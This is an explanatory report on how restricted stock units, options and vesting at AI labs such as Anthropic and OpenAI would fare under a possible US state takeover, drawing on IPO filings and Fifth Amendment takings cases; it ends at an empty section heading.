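# Employee equity, hiring and retention at AI labs that expect a state takeover

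## What do AI lab employees own, and what takeover might they expect?

Frontier AI labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta build the most capable artificial intelligence models. They compete for a small pool of researchers and engineers, and much of the pay they offer is in shares. The value of those shares depends on who runs the company and who gets its profits, and a government takeover could change both.

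A state takeover happens when a government gains control of a lab by buying or seizing its shares or assets, or by appointing a manager to run it. A government that buys a minority of the shares without gaining control has only a state stake. A takeover threshold is a condition announced in advance, such as a level of AI capability or a particular event, at which the state takes control. No country has enacted one. Company filings and press reports document fairly well what staff own, but evidence about what they should expect from the state comes from proposals, court cases and commentary.

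### One employee's grant

A hypothetical engineer joins a private lab in January 2027. On top of her salary, she receives a grant (shares or rights to shares, given as pay) of 48,000 restricted stock units (RSUs). Each RSU is a promise to deliver one share once she has met stated conditions, usually that she still works at the lab. Investors are paying $20 a share at the time, so her grant is worth $960,000 on paper.

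The units become hers over four years, at 1,000 a month, a process called vesting. Vesting schedules traditionally start with a cliff, a first year in which nothing vests, though OpenAI has dropped its cliff. If she resigns after eleven months, she leaves with no units. On her first anniversary 12,000 units vest at once, and another 1,000 vest each month after that. If she resigns after thirty months, she keeps 30,000 units and loses 18,000. If the share price is $50 by then, she forfeits $900,000 by leaving, and that amount is the grant's retention value. Companies often add new grants each year, so the retention value of a good engineer's equity rarely falls to zero.

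The lab could have given her stock options instead. An option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed on the day of the award, here $20. With the share at $50, she would pay $960,000 to exercise all 48,000 options and receive shares worth $2.4 million, a gain of $1.44 million. The same number of RSUs would be worth the full $2.4 million. With the share at $15, her options would be useless, while the RSUs would still be worth $720,000. Options therefore suit people who join very early, when the fixed price is close to nothing and an option is worth almost as much as a share.

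Some contracts also provide for acceleration, which means that equity vests early if a certain event happens. Single-trigger acceleration requires only a change of control. Double-trigger acceleration also requires that the employee lose her job or that the job get materially worse.

Employees can't easily sell vested shares in a private company, because the shares have no public market. From time to time the company may arrange a tender offer, in which staff can sell some of their shares to investors or to the company. Anthropic ran one in 2025. According to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*, people with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each. In a larger one in April 2026, buyers took about 180 million shares at $25.91 each, or $4.66 billion in all, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's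 Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, which cites the company's stock market filing. Seven months later Anthropic listed at $83 a share, so anyone who sold in April got less than a third of the listing price.

A listing opens a public market for a company's shares, but insiders usually face a lock-up, a period in which they may not sell some or all of their shares. Lock-ups often last three to six months, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic IPO Makes 5,100 Staff Millionaires on Paper*, though Anthropic chose a staggered release that let eligible staff sell up to a tenth of their holdings on the first day.

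### How much equity the labs hand out

OpenAI's stock pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across roughly 4,000 people, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026). The total was 46.2% of the company's revenue. Google's staff averaged about a sixth as much, adjusted for inflation, in the run-up to its listing in the early 2000s. Some researchers get far more than OpenAI's average. Tim Tully, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, told Fortune that a research scientist's grant at a start-up in its fourth large funding round can run from $2 million to $4 million.

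Anthropic's numbers are better documented, because the company listed on the Nasdaq exchange on November 19, 2026 and had to publish a prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) uses the final version, and lists 1.77 billion shares under option and 1.03 billion under RSUs. At the $83 offer price, these come to $232.5 billion, before subtracting the $5.2 billion or so that option holders would have to pay to exercise their options, at an average of $2.91 a share. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so the gross average is $43.9 million per employee.

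OpenAI's $1.5 million and Anthropic's $43.9 million are not comparable. OpenAI's figure is one year's pay, while Anthropic's is the market value, after a steep rise in the share price, of all awards made since the company's founding in 2021 that are still outstanding.

The $43.9 million average is also a poor guide to what a typical Anthropic employee has, because holdings are very uneven. According to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*, Hill.com, a marketplace for private shares, estimated after the listing that about 5,100 employees had more than $1 million, about 2,800 had more than $10 million and nearly 600 had more than $100 million. If the 2,800 include the 600, as Mint's wording suggests, just over half the staff have more than $10 million and the median holding is probably not far above that, perhaps a quarter of the average. IBTimes UK counts the two groups separately, which would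 raise the median. Both readings rely on outside estimates, since Anthropic has not published the distribution.

Much of the spread comes from when people joined. Andrew Benson told CNN that someone hired in 2023 or 2024 could end up well ahead of a more senior colleague who joined in 2026. Krishna Rao, the chief financial officer, had both seniority and an early start. He joined in April 2024 and has an interest in about 9.5 million shares, nearly all through options, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. At the offer price, those shares are worth close to $790 million before exercise costs.

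The seven co-founders do little to skew this average. Each holds about 240 million shares, worth some $20 billion at $83 a share, but only 2.8 million of them are options or RSUs. Together, the founders' options and RSUs make up less than 1% of the pool. The $232.5 billion leaves out shares that founders and staff already own outright, so the average understates their total holdings. The average could also be too high, because former employees and consultants may hold some of the options, while the divisor counts only current employees.

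In the United States, shares delivered under an RSU are taxed as wages, and federal and state income tax can take around half of their value from a well-paid Californian. Some of the remainder will go to charity. Anthropic's co-founders have each pledged 80% of their equity, though the pledges are revocable. Anthropic also matches staff donations. People hired before May 17, 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares, which the company matches three to one. Later hires can pledge up to a quarter, matched one to one.

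The important split for retention is between vested and unvested equity, and the filings allow a rough estimate of each. At the end of June, the outstanding options had a paper gain of $98.2 billion, of which $50.1 billion, or 51%, was on vested options, according to IBTimes UK. If that proportion still held in November, about $70 billion of the options' value at the offer price had yet to vest. The RSUs, none of which had met their service condition, were worth another $85 billion. So roughly $155 billion, two thirds of the pool, would lapse if the entire staff resigned. This estimate is crude because the split will have changed since June as options vested and people exercised them, but the unvested part is unlikely to be small.

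Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026, so more than four in five had been there for less than 21 months. Headcount grew by about 170% in the last year of that period, so roughly six in ten had been there for less than a year. If their grants follow the usual four-year pattern, most staff still have most of their equity left to vest. Benson told CNN that very few people leave, and that staff understand what they would be giving up.

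An expected takeover puts much less of a researcher's wealth at risk at Google DeepMind or Meta than at OpenAI or Anthropic. DeepMind researchers receive shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Meta's researchers receive shares in Meta. Both companies earn most of their revenue from advertising. Both have also been public for many years, so researchers can sell their shares after they vest without waiting for a tender offer. As an illustration, if AI research accounted for a fifth of Alphabet's market value and the state seized the research unit without paying anything, a DeepMind researcher's shares would lose about a fifth of their value. The same seizure at OpenAI or Anthropic would leave the shares nearly worthless. Nobody knows how much of Alphabet's value AI research really accounts for, since Google has built AI into its search engine and its cloud business and investors do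 not price the parts separately. A researcher whom the state moved out of Alphabet would also normally lose her unvested stock units, unless somebody arranged otherwise, because she would no longer be an Alphabet employee.

### What taking control could mean

People who talk about nationalizing AI can have very different arrangements in mind, and an employee's shares fare differently under each.

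| Form | What the state acquires | What the employee is left with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| State stake | A minority of the shares, without control | The whole grant, slightly diluted if the company issues new shares |
| Majority stake | More than half of the votes | Some or all of her shares, in a company that the state runs |
| Full purchase or seizure | Every share | Compensation for shares she owns, and an uncertain claim for unvested awards |
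| Seizure of control shares | Only the shares that carry the deciding votes | All her ordinary shares, and no payment |
| Seizure of assets | Model weights, data centers, patents | Shares in a company with little left except a claim for compensation |
| Appointed management | The authority to run the company | Her shares, under a manager whom the shareholders did not choose |

Taking a controlling stake can cost the state much less than taking the whole company. Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, uses a hypothetical company with 100 million shares at $2 each. Taking all of them costs about $200 million. Taking 51% costs $102 million and gives the government the same power to hire and fire directors and executives. Private owners keep the other 49% and may or may not persuade a court that they have lost something too.

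That arithmetic assumes that votes and money go together, and at AI companies they often do not. Mark Zuckerberg owns about 13% of Meta's stock and controls 61% of its votes. A nonprofit with 26% of OpenAI's stock appoints OpenAI's whole board. Anthropic has gone furthest. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document with which it registered its shares for sale, describes two special classes of stock. Class T lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial interest in the company, elect a majority of the board. Class F, a single share that belongs to a company of the co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters. Neither has any claim on profits. (Anthropic has also created a Class E for its employees, with votes on a few limited matters and no economic rights. An employee's money is in Class A.)

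Porcaro suggests that a government could seize just the two controlling classes and leave the rest. It would probably owe some compensation, since control of Anthropic has value, but the amount might fall far below the $1.4 trillion valuation that the company was seeking. The government could thus take over the lab without buying out its employees, who would keep all their shares and receive nothing, while the new controller decided whether those shares would ever earn a profit. Porcaro admits that the approach is novel and that a court might well be skeptical, and lists engineers leaving as a possible complication. This is one commentator's argument, and no court has tested it.

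If the state instead seizes the company's assets, the company survives with its shareholders in place but loses what made it valuable. Any compensation goes to the company, which must pay its creditors before shareholders receive anything. An AI lab's most important assets are its model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), which can be copied in hours.

Appointed management requires no change of ownership. In 1952 President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce to take over and run most of the country's steel mills during a labor dispute, but shareholders kept their shares. The Supreme Court ruled that Truman lacked the authority to do this.

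Unlike everything in the table, compelled work applies to people rather than property. A government could in principle require researchers to stay in their jobs, or forbid them to work for anyone else, without owning any shares in the lab. This would not be a takeover on its own, but it is relevant because a lab without its researchers is worth much less to whoever seizes it, and a state that expected many resignations might be tempted to make researchers stay.

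### What changes when the condition is public

If a takeover is unannounced, staff have no particular moment to prepare for. They may apply a rough discount to their shares for political risk, as employees of an oil company in an unstable country might. If the state publishes a threshold for takeover, an employee can estimate whether her shares will vest before her lab reaches it.

How much warning employees get of a takeover depends on what the threshold measures. They can see a limit on computing power approaching well in advance, because a lab plans and pays for a large training run months before it starts. A capability level is harder to foresee, but the lab's own researchers would see the test results before the public or the government did. An event, such as an accident with a dangerous pathogen, gives almost no notice. If officials can change the threshold as they go, employees have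 to predict what officials will do as well as how the technology will develop.

The employees whose shares are at stake do the work that brings a lab closer to the takeover threshold, and some of them run the tests that would show whether the lab had crossed it. Workers facing ordinary political risk don't have this influence. An oil worker, for example, cannot hasten or delay a nationalization by working faster or slower. Whether AI researchers would change how they work to protect their shares is an open question, since no lab has ever operated under a takeover threshold.

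An employee who knows the threshold also needs to know her recovery rate, the share of her grant's value that she would receive in a takeover. The engineer with 48,000 units would own 30,000 shares by her thirtieth month. If the state took over then, paid the full market price for those shares and let her 18,000 unvested units lapse, her recovery rate would be 62.5%, even though the state had paid everyone in full for everything they owned. A law that specified the threshold but not the treatment of unvested awards would leave staff guessing at their recovery rate.

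### How real the prospect is

No proposal from American politicians or officials in 2026 sets a threshold for a state takeover, but there was a great deal of related activity, some of it coercive.

The sharpest conflict was between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which wanted to use Claude, Anthropic's family of models, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Negotiations broke down, and in February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. On March 3, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars it from Pentagon contracts and from contractors' work for the Pentagon.

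The courts have split. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in August a federal district court found the government's actions retaliatory and contrary to the First Amendment. On September 25 a panel of the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation two to one. The rulings concern different statutes, as the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The district court dealt with a military procurement law that requires a bad motive on the supplier's part, and found none. The appeals panel read a 2018 supply-chain law as requiring only that the Pentagon's worry be reasonable, and found it enough that Claude might refuse to cooperate during an operation, whatever its developer intended. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the administration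 opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Exclusion from contracts is far from a takeover, but an employee might fairly conclude from the case that the government will use strong powers against a lab that refuses it something, and that at least some judges will defer when it invokes national security. In June the Commerce Department also put export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company switched them off for all customers to comply, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department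 later lifted the restrictions, but while they lasted, the state decided whether Anthropic could sell its best models without owning any of the company.

Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take 50% of the AI companies, with seats on their boards and dividends for citizens. OpenAI considered giving the government a 5% stake, according to a July report, *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (Chivers, 2026). *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) cites a Financial Times account in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that all the leading labs give the same share. If the labs issued new shares to provide these stakes, each employee's percentage ownership would shrink by about a twentieth.

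Whether Sanders's 50% would amount to a takeover is harder to judge. At a company where each share has one vote, 50% is just short of a majority. At Anthropic, Class F has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so half of the ordinary voting shares would carry only about a quarter of those votes. They would also have no say over the directors whom the trust elects. Whether the plan amounted to a takeover would therefore depend more on how many board seats it included than on the percentage.

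Trump has also sounded warm about government stakes. In June he told reporters that the government might take equity in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which would make the public a "partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). In November he said it was "probably not too late" for the government to own a piece of Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips (Mint, *‘Maybe I should do it’*). These remarks are harder to dismiss because his administration already holds stakes in 41 companies, including about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, by the count of the Cato Institute, a think tank (CBS News, *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*). Tad DeHaven of Cato told CBS that the administration had built this portfolio without approval from Congress, whereas earlier governments usually bought into companies during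 a war or a crisis and with lawmakers' consent. Most of these holdings are far more like OpenAI's 5% than like a seizure.

Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 and are preparing several AI bills. Their plans cover independent safety tests for advanced models, legal liability for harm and the electricity costs of data centers, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*. The FRONTIER Act might come closest to setting a capability threshold that triggers government action. In November, Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting it to add disclosure and audit requirements that would apply when AI systems help to build their successors, according to Politico reporting cited by Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

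A tougher bill from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar does set a numerical threshold, which *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes) puts at 10^25 operations of training computation, a level the leading labs passed years ago. Crossing it would trigger a pause until a federal review system is running. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that labs would then need permits from a new Department of Artificial Intelligence, whose head could change the definition of "advanced" AI as the technology changed. Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and individual employees could be barred from the industry for ten. A permit system would give the state a veto over a lab's main activity but leave the shares with their owners. Employees' grants might still lose much of their value, and no compensation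 would be due because the state would not have taken the shares.

The bill's prospects look poor for now. It was still in committee in November, and unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress convenes, so its sponsors would have to introduce it again. Trump opposes mandatory federal restrictions on AI, and the Democrats' majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate fall short of the two thirds needed to override a veto. The White House prefers a voluntary accord. At a meeting on December 3, the accord's signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to hire outside auditors of model safety by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

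## What happens to employees' shares in a takeover?

How much of her equity's value an employee recovers depends on what she holds and what the state takes. No court has priced an AI lab's shares after a takeover, so the relevant law comes from disputes over farmland, steel plate and mortgage companies. American courts have settled what the government owes for property that somebody clearly owns, but they have decided much less about unvested grants, which made up roughly two thirds of Anthropic's employee equity when the company listed.

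### Shares the employee already owns

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the Supreme Court defined this as the property's full equivalent in money, which should leave the owner as well off as if the government had taken nothing. Courts normally use market value on the date of the taking, which is the cash price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. An engineer with 30,000 vested shares trading at $50 should therefore get $1.5 million.

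An employee can't expect a higher payout for her shares just because the state badly wants the lab. Under *Miller*, courts exclude any special value that the property has to the government. If a model is worth $10 billion to commercial buyers and $100 billion to an army, its owners have lost $10 billion, and their compensation is based on that amount.

If the state takes only a majority stake, what it owes the engineer may depend on whose shares it takes. Under *Miller*, when the government takes part of a single tract of land, it must also pay for damage to the part the owner keeps, but not for damage to the owner's separate tracts next door. If the state took 51% of every holder's shares, the engineer could argue that the takeover had damaged her other 49%. If it bought out the founders and big investors instead, her shares would be more like the separate tracts, and the state might owe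 her nothing for damage to them. This is an inference from a rule about land, which courts might not extend to stock.

Private labs are harder to value because their shares have no daily price. The Court admitted in *Miller* that when similar property has not sold recently, or not in significant amounts, a valuation is at best "a guess by informed persons". That guess could be far off. Anthropic listed in November 2026 at more than three times the price in its April tender offer, and a judge valuing the shares in July would have had little evidence besides the April price.

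Employees might also wait a long time for the money. The Congressional Research Service's *Takings Decisions of the U.S. Supreme Court* distinguishes condemnation, in which the government goes to court to take property and pays for it, from a suit by an owner whose property the government took without paying. Condemnation is quicker for the owner, though the first payment may not be final. In *Miller*, the government deposited $2,550 for one tract, and the court paid $850 to each of its three owners. The jury then valued the land at less, and the owners had to repay the difference. This deposit procedure comes from a 1931 statute on land, so a law for taking over labs would need its own procedure, or thousands of employees might have to sue.

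### Would the state have to undo a price fall that it caused?

Announcing a threshold would probably lower a lab's share price well before any takeover. If the engineer's shares fall from $50 to $30 on the news and the state later pays her $30 a share, it pays $600,000 less for her holding alone because of its own announcement. The Supreme Court's decisions on land suggest that the state should not be allowed to do this.

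The doctrine grew out of cases in which owners gained from a project. In *Miller*, the federal government took land in northern California in December 1938 to move a railroad out of the way of a new reservoir. A settlement called Boomtown had sprung up along one probable route, and two of the owners in the case were real estate dealers. The Court held that the jury was right to ignore any rise in price that the project caused after August 1937, when the government definitely committed itself to the project.

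In *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961), the Supreme Court applied the same logic to a fall in value, holding that judges must exclude any loss caused by the prospect of the taking once the government "was committed" to the project. The Court confirmed in *United States v. Reynolds* (1970) that a project's own effect on the price should neither reduce nor increase the award. Under this rule, the engineer would get $50 a share.

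It is hard to say when a government that has set a threshold for takeover has committed itself. A judge, rather than a jury, would apply the test in *Miller*, which is whether the property was probably within the scope of the project from the time of the commitment. A threshold commits the state to take over any lab that crosses it, and perhaps none will. Staff could rely on *Reynolds*, in which the Court did not require the original plans to name the property. It was enough that, during planning or early construction, it became evident that land in that position would probably be needed. A lab a few months from the threshold fits this description fairly well, but a lab two years behind fits it badly, even though its shares may have fallen just as far.

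Price changes before the commitment date still count. Congress had authorized money for the California project in 1935, but the trial court ignored price changes only from August 1937. By analogy, if a lab's shares fell while Congress was still debating a threshold, employees might have to bear that part of the loss.

The government could also argue that regulation, rather than the coming takeover, had pushed the price down. A threshold law would probably arrive together with safety tests, permits or limits on sales. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered a similar argument about land in *United States v. 480.00 Acres of Land* (2009). In 1981 the county limited building on wetlands near Everglades National Park to one house per forty acres. Congress expanded the park to cover the land in 1989, and the condemnation cases began in 2000. The owners argued that federal officials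 had pushed for the strict zoning to make the land cheap. The court ruled that courts may disregard a regulation when valuing land only if its primary purpose was to lower the value, or if officials enacted it with the specific intent of doing so before a condemnation. The owners had asked for $1,500 to $2,000 an acre and got $700 to $900.

They had objected that no government would admit to such a purpose. The judges called the concern valid but adopted the standard anyway. A government that restricted powerful models for safety reasons would easily meet that standard. If half of the $20 fall in the engineer's shares came from such restrictions and half from the prospect of a takeover, she might get $40 a share.

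Another part of *Virginia Electric* is worse for staff. The power company had bought a right to flood 1,540 acres in the hope of building a dam, but it never received the federal license the dam required. Because the government controls navigable rivers, the Court excluded all the value that came from water power and allowed payment only for the value of other uses of the land. Three dissenting justices would have awarded nothing. If labs needed federal permits to train their best models, as Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar have proposed, the government could argue that the value of those models had always depended on a permission it was free to refuse. The analogy is loose, since federal power over rivers is unusually strong, but a permit law would help the government make that argument.

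The project rule also protects only people who still own their shares when the state takes them. In *Danforth v. United States* (1939), the U.S. Supreme Court treated price changes caused by a law authorizing a project as an ordinary risk of ownership. An employee who sells at $30 in a tender offer has no claim to the other $20, even if the buyer later collects $50 from the government. Investors who trusted the courts to apply the rule would bid the price back up, so a deep and lasting fall would suggest that investors lacked that trust.

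A legislature can avoid some of this uncertainty by fixing a valuation period that ends before the announcement. When Britain nationalized its aircraft and shipbuilding companies in 1977, it based compensation on their value in the six months to the end of February 1974, before the election that brought the Labour Party to power. This protected owners from any fall in value caused by the threat of nationalization, but gave them nothing for growth over the following three years. The European Court of Human Rights accepted the arrangement in *Lithgow v. United Kingdom* (1986). Staff at an AI lab could lose far more from the missed growth than they would gain from the protection. Such a law would be hard to defend in the United States, where courts value property on the date of the taking.

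### Options and unvested units

If the exercise price is $20 and the share price is $50, vested options on 30,000 shares have a gain of $900,000. The government would probably have to pay for the options, because the Supreme Court has awarded compensation for an option to renew a lease. It is less clear whether a court would award more than the gain, although an option with several years left is worth more because the share price may still rise.

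An employee who expects a takeover can avoid the question of what happens to unexercised options by exercising hers first, so that she owns shares. This would cost the engineer $600,000 plus any tax due. Exercising is far cheaper for early staff at Anthropic, whose exercise prices are a small fraction of the share price.

The most awkward precedent for unvested options and RSUs is *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923). Omnia had a contract to buy steel plate from a Pittsburgh manufacturer at well below market price. In 1917 the government requisitioned the manufacturer's entire output for the following year and ordered it not to deliver to Omnia. Omnia claimed $990,000. The Supreme Court agreed that the contract was property, but held that the government had taken the steel and not the contract. The requisition had made the contract impossible to perform, and the government does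 not have to compensate losses of that kind.

The Court gave the example of someone who has agreed to work for another person and is then drafted into the army. The government has not taken the employment contract. The Court also worried about how much the government would owe if Omnia won. The government had taken over railroads, shipyards and telephone lines during the war, and on Omnia's theory it would have had to pay for an enormous number of broken contracts. An AI lab has thousands of employees with unvested awards, so a court might well have the same worry.

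*Omnia* fits a takeover of a lab quite closely. The lab has promised to deliver 18,000 more shares if the engineer keeps working there. If the state takes every existing share and forbids new ones, the lab cannot keep its promise, but the state has not acquired that promise.

*Mitchell v. United States* (1925) supports the same conclusion. The Mitchells grew and canned a special grade of corn on 440 acres in Maryland, which the army took for a weapons testing ground. They received $76,000 for the land. No other suitable land was available, so they sued for another $100,000 for the loss of their business. The Supreme Court rejected the claim because the government had taken only the land, and the destruction of the business was incidental. A War Department representative had publicly promised compensation for all losses, and the Secretary of War had given similar assurances, but these promises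 did not entitle the Mitchells to the extra money. Lab staff should therefore be wary of an official's promise to compensate them unless it is also in the statute.

There is one modern case about an employee's unvested stock. Anthony Piszel became chief financial officer of Freddie Mac, one of the two giant American mortgage companies, in November 2006. His signing bonus was $5 million in RSUs, vesting over four years. The government took control of Freddie Mac in September 2008, and two weeks later the company's regulator had him dismissed without cause. The regulator also ordered Freddie Mac to pay him no severance and to stop his stock from vesting. By his account, he had received 19,735 of his 78,940 units, a quarter of the total.

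Piszel sued the government for taking his contract rights and lost. In *Piszel v. United States* (2016), the Federal Circuit, which hears appeals in most suits for money against the federal government, accepted that those rights were property. (One of the three judges did not join that part of the opinion.) But it found no taking, because he could still have sued Freddie Mac for breach of contract. He had waited almost six years, however, and so had missed the five-year deadline for a contract suit. The Cato Institute, in *Piszel v. United States*, objected that the ruling lets the government avoid liability whenever the injured person might be able to sue somebody else. The Supreme Court declined to take the case.

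The missing 59,205 units had been worth about $3.75 million when Freddie Mac granted them. At 88 cents, the closing price on the first trading day after the takeover, they were worth about $52,000. Even a complete legal victory could have been worth little, depending on the date the court used to value the units.

Most engineers would be in a weaker position than Piszel, whose contract let some of his units keep vesting if the company dismissed him without cause. An ordinary RSU lapses when the job ends, so an engineer whom the new managers dismissed would normally have no broken promise to sue over. If they kept her on, the lab would still owe her shares as her units vested, and she could sue it for damages if it had none to deliver.

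Announcing the threshold in advance could strengthen an employee's claim against the lab but would weaken her claim against the government. A lab that failed to deliver shares might argue that the takeover had made delivery impossible. The judges in *Piszel* noted that this defense can fail when a company accepted the risk of government action, and a lab that kept granting RSUs after the state had published a threshold could hardly call the takeover a surprise. Under the same ruling, a restriction that already exists when people sign a contract limits what they own from the start. If a 2027 law provided that unvested awards lapse in a takeover, someone hired in 2028 would have almost no claim against the government for a taking. Someone hired in 2026 would have a better claim, though *Omnia* would still be an obstacle.

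The best precedent for employees may be *Almota Farmers Elevator & Warehouse Co. v. United States* (1973). A company owned grain storage buildings on leased land and had good reason to expect its landlord to keep renewing the lease. The U.S. Supreme Court held that compensation for the buildings should reflect that expectation, because a buyer would have paid for it. An employee could argue that her unvested grant should likewise be valued on the assumption that she would have stayed, as nearly everyone at Anthropic does. But unlike the storage company, which already owned its buildings, she does not yet own the shares, and she cannot sell an unvested grant.

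Unless the takeover law provided otherwise, the government would most likely pay nothing for unvested awards, though some staff would have a contract claim against the lab. In private takeovers, buyers often replace unvested awards with cash or their own shares on the same vesting schedule. Acceleration clauses in some contracts would turn part of the award into vested shares.

### When the state takes the assets

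If the state takes a lab's model weights and data centers, how much it owes the company may depend on whether it also takes over the business. In *Mitchell* the government had no use for a corn cannery. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the army had taken over a working laundry in Omaha for more than three years. A jury awarded the company $252,000 in rent and about $46,000 for damage to the plant and machinery, but nothing for the customers it had lost. The Supreme Court held that the company could also claim for those customers, because the government had in effect taken over the business. A state that kept running a lab's business would be in the same position as the army, while one that took the weights for military use and left the company to find other work could try to rely on *Mitchell*.

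After lenders, some investors may also be paid before staff. Suppose a private lab has a billion shares, each worth $50, and $6 billion of debt. Investors hold 400 million of the shares as preferred stock, which entitles them to $20 a share ahead of common shareholders if the company winds up. The state seizes the assets, which a court values at $20 billion without the business. Lenders take $6 billion and preferred shareholders take $8 billion. The remaining $6 billion comes to $10 for each of the 600 million common shares.

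The engineer gets $300,000 for her 30,000 vested shares instead of $1.5 million. Options with a $20 exercise price are worthless. If the court had valued the whole business at $56 billion, every share would have brought $50, so most of the loss in this example comes from the valuation. Staff also lose out because investors with preferred stock are paid first. At a listed company, staff usually rank equally with investors, because preferred stock normally converts into common stock at the listing.

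Employees would also have little control over the lawsuit. The claim belongs to the company, and its board decides whether to sue, settle or distribute any money recovered. If the state has appointed the board, the board may never sue.

### What shareholders received in 2008

When the British government nationalized the bank Northern Rock in February 2008, during the financial crisis, its shareholders, including employees, received nothing. The bank had relied on emergency lending for months. Under Parliament's compensation scheme, an independent valuer had to assume that the bank had no state support and could not continue in business. He therefore valued the shares, which had last traded at 90 pence, at nothing. Shareholders argued that the bank had more assets than debts and had only run short of cash. British courts rejected their case, as did the European Court of Human Rights in *Grainger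 v. United Kingdom* (2012).

In September 2008 the American government took control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac without buying their shares, so the shareholders kept their stock and were paid nothing. It put both companies under a conservator, a government agency with the powers of the shareholders, directors and officers. The Treasury promised financial support, and received senior preferred stock and the right to buy 79.9% of the common shares for almost nothing. On the next trading day Fannie Mae's common stock fell by about 90% and Freddie Mac's by more than 80%. The stock stayed cheap for well over a decade, then rose sharply in 2025 on hopes that the companies would return to private control.

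In 2012 the government changed the terms so that nearly all of the companies' profits went to the Treasury. Cooper, Thompson and colleagues (2022), representing one shareholder, argued in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* that this took the companies' earnings in perpetuity. The shareholder had lost in the Federal Circuit, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal. In August 2025 the Federal Circuit also upheld the dismissal of a suit that other shareholders had brought on the companies' behalf. Shareholders' one large success was a 2023 jury award of $612 million for breach of contract, but nearly all of it was for preferred stock, which employees rarely hold.

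The government took about 80% of the insurer AIG's equity in return for an $85 billion rescue loan. Existing shareholders kept the rest and received no payment. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued, and in 2015 a trial judge ruled that the Federal Reserve had no authority to demand the equity but awarded no damages. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Revisiting Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Takings Lawsuits*, he reasoned that shareholders would have lost everything if the government had not stepped in. An appeals court threw out the finding of illegality in 2017 because the claim belonged to AIG, not its shareholders.

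All of these companies were failing, or at least could not have carried on without public money. Northern Rock's valuer and the AIG judge could therefore conclude that the shares would have been worth nothing without state intervention. But a lab that the state took over because its models had become too capable would probably be worth a great deal without the takeover, so valuing its shares the same way would produce a large award.

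This advantage would shrink if an accident triggered the takeover. A lab whose model had helped somebody release a dangerous pathogen might face legal claims for more than its assets were worth, and the government could plausibly say it had rescued a bankrupt company. It could make a weaker version of this argument about a lab that depended on public loans or military contracts.

The recovery rates below compare what an employee gets, before tax, with what her holding would have been worth without the takeover. They assume that the lab is solvent and that the takeover law has no special provision for staff. The figures for seized assets come from the hypothetical lab with a $20 billion award.

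| Form of takeover | Vested shares | Vested options | Unvested options and RSUs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full purchase or seizure | 100% of market value (settled); price fall from the threshold added back (inference, fairly strong) | 100% of the gain over the exercise price (inference, fairly strong) | 0% from the state; possible contract claim against the lab (inference) |
| Majority stake | 100% for shares taken (settled); the rest kept, with an uncertain claim for lost value (inference) | Kept; no payment unless the state takes them too (inference) | Kept while the job lasts; no payment (inference) |
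| Seizure of control shares | Kept; 0% in compensation (inference, untested) | Kept; 0% in compensation (inference, untested) | Kept while the job lasts; 0% in compensation (inference, untested) |
| Seizure of assets | 20% in the example; lenders and preferred holders paid first (order settled, amount hypothetical) | 0% in the example (hypothetical) | Options 0%; RSUs up to 20% if they vest before the payout (hypothetical) |
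| Appointed management | Kept; 0% in compensation at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac (record from failing firms) | Kept; 0% in compensation (inference) | Kept while the job lasts; the regulator stopped Piszel's vesting when he lost his job (one case) |

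## What is a grant worth when a takeover is expected?

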